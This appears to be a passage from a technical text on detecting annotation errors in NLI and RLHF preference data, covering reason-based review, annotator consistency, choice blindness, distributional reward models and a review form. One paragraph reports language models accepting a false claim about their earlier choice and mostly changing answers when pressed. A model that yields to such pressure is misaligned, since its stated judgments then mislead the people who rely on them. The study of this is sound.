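In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used annotators' own reasons to separate errors from valid differences. They took 500 sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about from ChaosNLI, a language-inference dataset in which 100 crowd workers labeled each pair. In the first round, four annotators trained in computational linguistics chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, giving 1,933 reasons.

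At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each pair, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own reason for it.

In one pair, the first sentence says newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives no maximum. A third chose "contradiction" because the first sentence mentions cents, not $5, and the fourth chose "entailment". These last two later rejected their own reasons, leaving only "neutral". But two of the other three annotators accepted the reason for "contradiction", so a majority vote among those three would have kept that label.

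If each label is counted once per sentence pair, the annotators gave 878 labels, of which 129 (14.7%) were errors by this rule. The pairs still had 1.5 valid labels on average.

#### How well automatic scores found the errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then ranked the 878 labels by several scores. In the table, average precision summarizes the hit rate over the whole ranking. Metadata Archaeology compares each label's loss at every epoch with the loss histories of labels known to be right or wrong.

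| Score | Average precision | Hit rate, top 100 | Recall, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 14.7% | 11.4% |
| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7% | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| Dataset cartography (confidence) | 22.8% | 23.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4, shown the reasons | 31.3% | 46.0% | 35.9% |
| Votes of the 100 crowd workers | 32.5% | 35.0% | 27.3% |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8% | 42.0% | 32.6% |
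| Colleagues' approval of the reasons | 46.5% | 47.0% | 36.7% |
| Votes of the four annotators, ties broken by cartography | 50.4% | not reported | not reported |

The scores based on training history were only slightly better than chance. Roughly half or more of their top 100 labels were valid labels on sentence pairs with several valid answers, so high loss mostly reflected disagreement. However, the models were trained on only 500 pairs, without the reasons that GPT-4 was given.

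The last row is the most useful for a review team. Counting votes leaves many ties, since a label can have only one to four votes, and cartography ordered the tied labels well. A team with a few labels per item could therefore rank labels first by votes and then by loss.

The four annotators' votes gave better results, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues take this as a sign that a few trained people are more useful than a large crowd. However, the comparison favors the four because they later judged which labels counted as errors.

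To avoid the cost of human annotation, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write and judge the reasons for labels. The best of 12 combinations of model and prompt found 31 of the human-identified errors in its top 100. Eight of the 12 found fewer than cartography did.

They also removed the labels that the annotators had rejected and trained models to predict how the 100 crowd workers' votes would divide. The predictions got worse. This doesn't prove that the rejected labels were valid, because the crowd's votes also include mistakes, but it shows that removing errors doesn't always help a model predict disagreement.

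#### What a rejected reason means

Whether people reject their own reasons depends partly on how strict they are. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the VariErr judgments with a statistical model that separates the effects of the item, the person who wrote the reason, the person who judged it, and the pairing of writer and judge. It estimates that an average judge accepts a typical reason about 90% of the time, compared with about 76% for a judge one standard deviation stricter and about 97% for a judge one standard deviation more lenient.

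Some annotators also consistently accepted one another's reasons more than others did. Chew and colleagues see this as a sign that annotators had stable, differing interpretations, and conclude that the data fit a separate truth for each annotator better than a single shared one. Annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, so they usually stood by labels that others disputed. But people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge, and four annotators are too few to rule that out.

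### Checking whether people answer consistently

A label is poor evidence of a person's preference if they would label the same item differently next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points, the paper's threshold for inconsistency, in 20% of comparisons in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

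Similar prompts can deserve different ratings, so the better evidence comes from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that make the same request in different words. Ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, then rated a reworded version 0.

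Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 PRISM cases of conflicting scores mentioned earlier into four categories by cause. In 25 cases, they judged that the person had no real opinion. For example, one participant had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 14 cases to opinions formed on the spot, four to faulty measurement and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts depend on their view of which content people can have opinions about.

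Removing inconsistent annotators also changes the aggregate labels. In PluriHarms, it reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. The scale could explain part of this difference, since someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A team that filters annotators this way should still expect higher harm ratings in its data.

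Consistency checks can't find a misunderstanding that someone applies every time. If the developer uses "helpful" to mean "easy to act on" and an annotator always reads it as "informative", that annotator will pass even when their labels don't follow the guideline. Inconsistent answers are still a good reason to give a person's labels less weight.

### Showing people their choice again

A quicker check is to show annotators the response they chose and ask them to confirm or explain the choice. Wu, who ran the label-swapping experiment on reward models described earlier, also tested this check on 50 online participants. Each participant compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to show participants the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice.

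Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps. One had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

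The 91% figure probably overstates how often people failed to notice the swaps. 40% of the participants showed some awareness of them, and nine who had never objected to a swap described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. They may have assumed the website had made a mistake. Many participants may also have had weak preferences, since their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

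If people will defend a choice they never made, their confirmation is weak evidence that a label is right, although failing to notice a swapped answer doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. A better test is to have them compare the responses again in the opposite order, without seeing their first answer. VariErr avoided much of the problem by mixing everyone's reasons together without names, and its annotators rejected 11% of their own reasons.

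Language models have a similar weakness. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the claim when the conversation still included their earlier reasoning. When it included only their choice, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu instead urged the models to reconsider a choice, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

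### Reward models that predict disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so it can't distinguish a pair on which everyone slightly prefers A from one on which people are sharply divided. The distributional models of Zhang and colleagues predict a range of scores instead. In one version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores of A and B then has:

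mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

ρ is the correlation between people's judgments of the two responses. The model treats a difference above 1.5 as a strong preference for A, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie. The same limits apply to B with the sign reversed. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted vote shares match the annotators' votes.

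The table shows the predicted votes for two pairs that both have a mean difference of 1.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Strongly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Strongly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

A vote for B would be suspicious on the first pair but not on the second. An ordinary reward model with a score gap of 1 on both pairs would give that vote the same loss on both.

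Distributional models improved the AUC for recognizing sharply divided pairs by about 0.16, from slightly worse than guessing. Even the best of them would rank a randomly chosen divided pair below an undivided one about a third of the time. This is good enough to decide which pairs should get extra labels, but not to decide whether a single label is a mistake or a legitimate disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues also used a distributional model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive, 21 involved disagreement about whether to comply or refuse, and eight had an unclear request. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports further gains from modeling variance on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets.

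A wide distribution can come from mistakes as well as legitimate disagreement. If careless annotators often click the wrong response on a certain kind of prompt, the model will learn a large variance there too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors before it models the remaining variation, but a mistake that is consistent with the person's other answers will survive.

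### Computing the loss for each annotator

Another approach is to predict each annotator's label. Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. One gives every annotator a separate output on a shared network. The other represents each annotator by a list of numbers that the network learns. This second design works better when there are thousands of annotators who have each labeled only a few items.

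The loss then measures how surprising a label is coming from a particular person. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer a brief answer A to a longer answer B. Ana usually chooses longer answers and Ben usually chooses shorter ones.

| Label | Probability, shared model | Loss | Probability, annotator's own model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses B | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Ana chooses A | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
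| Ben chooses B | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Under the shared model, Ana's and Ben's votes for B look equally suspicious. With a separate model for each person, Ana's vote for B looks normal, but Ben's vote for B and Ana's vote for A are worth reviewing. Ben may have misclicked or found something unusually good in the longer answer.

In *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, Jinadu and Ding (2023) applied this idea to posts labeled for hate speech and emotion. Labels with higher losses tended to be minority opinions, so they gave each annotator a separate model output and split that person's labels into low-loss and high-loss groups. In the hate-speech data, 55% of the low-loss labels matched the majority vote, compared with 49% of the high-loss ones, so the new ranking was only weakly related to agreement with the majority. But they did not check which high-loss labels were mistakes,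 so the result doesn't show that the ranking finds errors.

Their method also corrects suspect labels during training:

loss = (1 − w) × loss on the given label + ψ × w × loss on the model's own prediction

The weight w is the estimated probability that the label belongs to the high-loss group. Raising ψ pushes more dissenting labels toward the majority, so the developer still has to decide how much dissent to keep.

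Annotator models need many labels from each person, or at least from people with similar habits. They can also make careless labels look correct, because someone who always picks the longer response without reading either one is easy to predict, so nearly all of their labels will have low loss.

A simpler model keeps one set of rewards for everyone but gives each annotator k a reliability β_k, so the probability of choosing A becomes σ(β_k × gap). An annotator with β_k = 0 chooses at random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes such annotator-specific parameters as a common way to model differences between people. As with RE-PO, a careful annotator with unusual tastes, such as Ana, will look unreliable. *PrefMoE* (2026) found a similar weakness in a method that filters individual labels for control tasks. The filter gave limited protection as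 the number of annotators grew, because their preferences differed.

### What an expert can settle

Expert review works best when the label depends on a fact. A pharmacist, for example, can check the dose in a medical answer. Experts sometimes disagree about facts too, but they can point to evidence that others can check.

A reviewer can also correct a label that breaks a written guideline. If the guideline requires the model to ask about allergies before suggesting a recipe, a reviewer who knows the rule can check whether a response follows it. The rule may be bad, but that is a separate question from whether the label complies with it.

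When the choice depends on taste or values, expertise gives the reviewer no special authority. The pharmacist knows which side effects are common but not how many of them a worried patient would want to read about. If the pharmacist reverses a label because the chosen answer seems too long, the change replaces one person's preference with another's, but it still counts as a confirmed error in the hit rate.

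One reply is that preference data is meant to record the developer's judgment rather than everyone's taste. A developer has to decide how its product behaves and may hire annotators to apply that decision. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this the extension model, because the annotators extend the designers' judgment. It quotes the InstructGPT team as writing "we are aligning to our preferences". The team wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room and, when hiring, considered how often applicants agreed with the researchers. On this view, a reviewer who knows the developer's standard can correct a label even on a question of style.

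The paper contrasts extension with two other roles for annotators. They may supply evidence about something the designers want to know, in which case a reviewer with better evidence can overrule them. Or they may have authority of their own to help decide how the model should behave, in which case overruling a sincere choice defeats the purpose of asking them. A developer that describes its data as the public's preferences therefore can't let reviewers replace those preferences with the company's.

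The reply is convincing only if the developer writes the standard down before the review begins. Otherwise each reviewer supplies a private standard.

The instructions should therefore require reviewers to name the fact or rule behind every change, and to leave the label alone if there is neither. A change based on a rule should be recorded as a policy decision, along with the original label, so that the team can undo it if the rule changes.

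The team also has to apply a new rule to the pairs that weren't flagged. If most annotators preferred long answers and the developer now decides in favor of short ones, the labels that break the rule agree with the majority, so they have low losses and never reach a reviewer. The top of the ranking will mostly contain votes for short answers, which already follow the rule.

### A review form

A form can present these questions in order. The reviewer first compares the responses without seeing the label, then judges whether each is acceptable, and only then looks at the original choice. The table applies the form to three example pairs. The first pair is invented, and the necklace and video-game prompts come from Zhang and colleagues' examples of divided pairs, but their labels, votes and rule are also invented.

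| Question | Boiling water | Necklace | Video game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask? | Does water boil at a lower temperature in Denver than at sea level? | Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift? | What concepts would suit a game about overthrowing the US government? |
| How do the responses differ? | One says lower, the other says higher | One has 53 words, the other 356 | One offers ideas, the other refuses |
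| Reviewer's blind choice | "Lower" | The longer answer | The ideas |
| Is each response acceptable? | Only "lower" | Both | The ideas are, the refusal may not be |
| Original label | "Higher" | The shorter answer | The refusal |
| What decides the matter? | A fact | Taste | A guideline, if one covers fiction |
| Evidence | A physics reference | Five more votes, 3 to 2 for the shorter answer | "Allow political violence in fiction without usable instructions" |
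| Action | Reverse the label | Keep the label and all the votes | Reverse the label under the rule, or refer the pair if no rule exists |
| Entry in the record | Error | Contested | Policy decision |

The boiling-water label is the easiest to correct. Water boils at about 95°C in Denver because the air pressure is lower. The annotator may have liked the friendlier tone of the wrong answer, so the guideline should also state that accuracy matters more than tone.

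The reviewer preferred the longer answer in the necklace pair, but that is only one opinion. Counting the original label and the five new votes, four out of six people chose the shorter answer. If the training method accepts soft labels, the team can use a probability of 0.67 for that answer. Otherwise, the team can keep the original label, or leave the pair out and record why.

The correct label for the video-game pair depends on the guideline. If the guideline allows political violence in fiction, the reviewer checks that the ideas contain no usable instructions and reverses the label. If it doesn't mention fiction, the reviewer keeps the label and sends the pair to whoever is responsible for the guideline. That person's decision should apply to every similar request in the dataset, including those whose labels had low loss.
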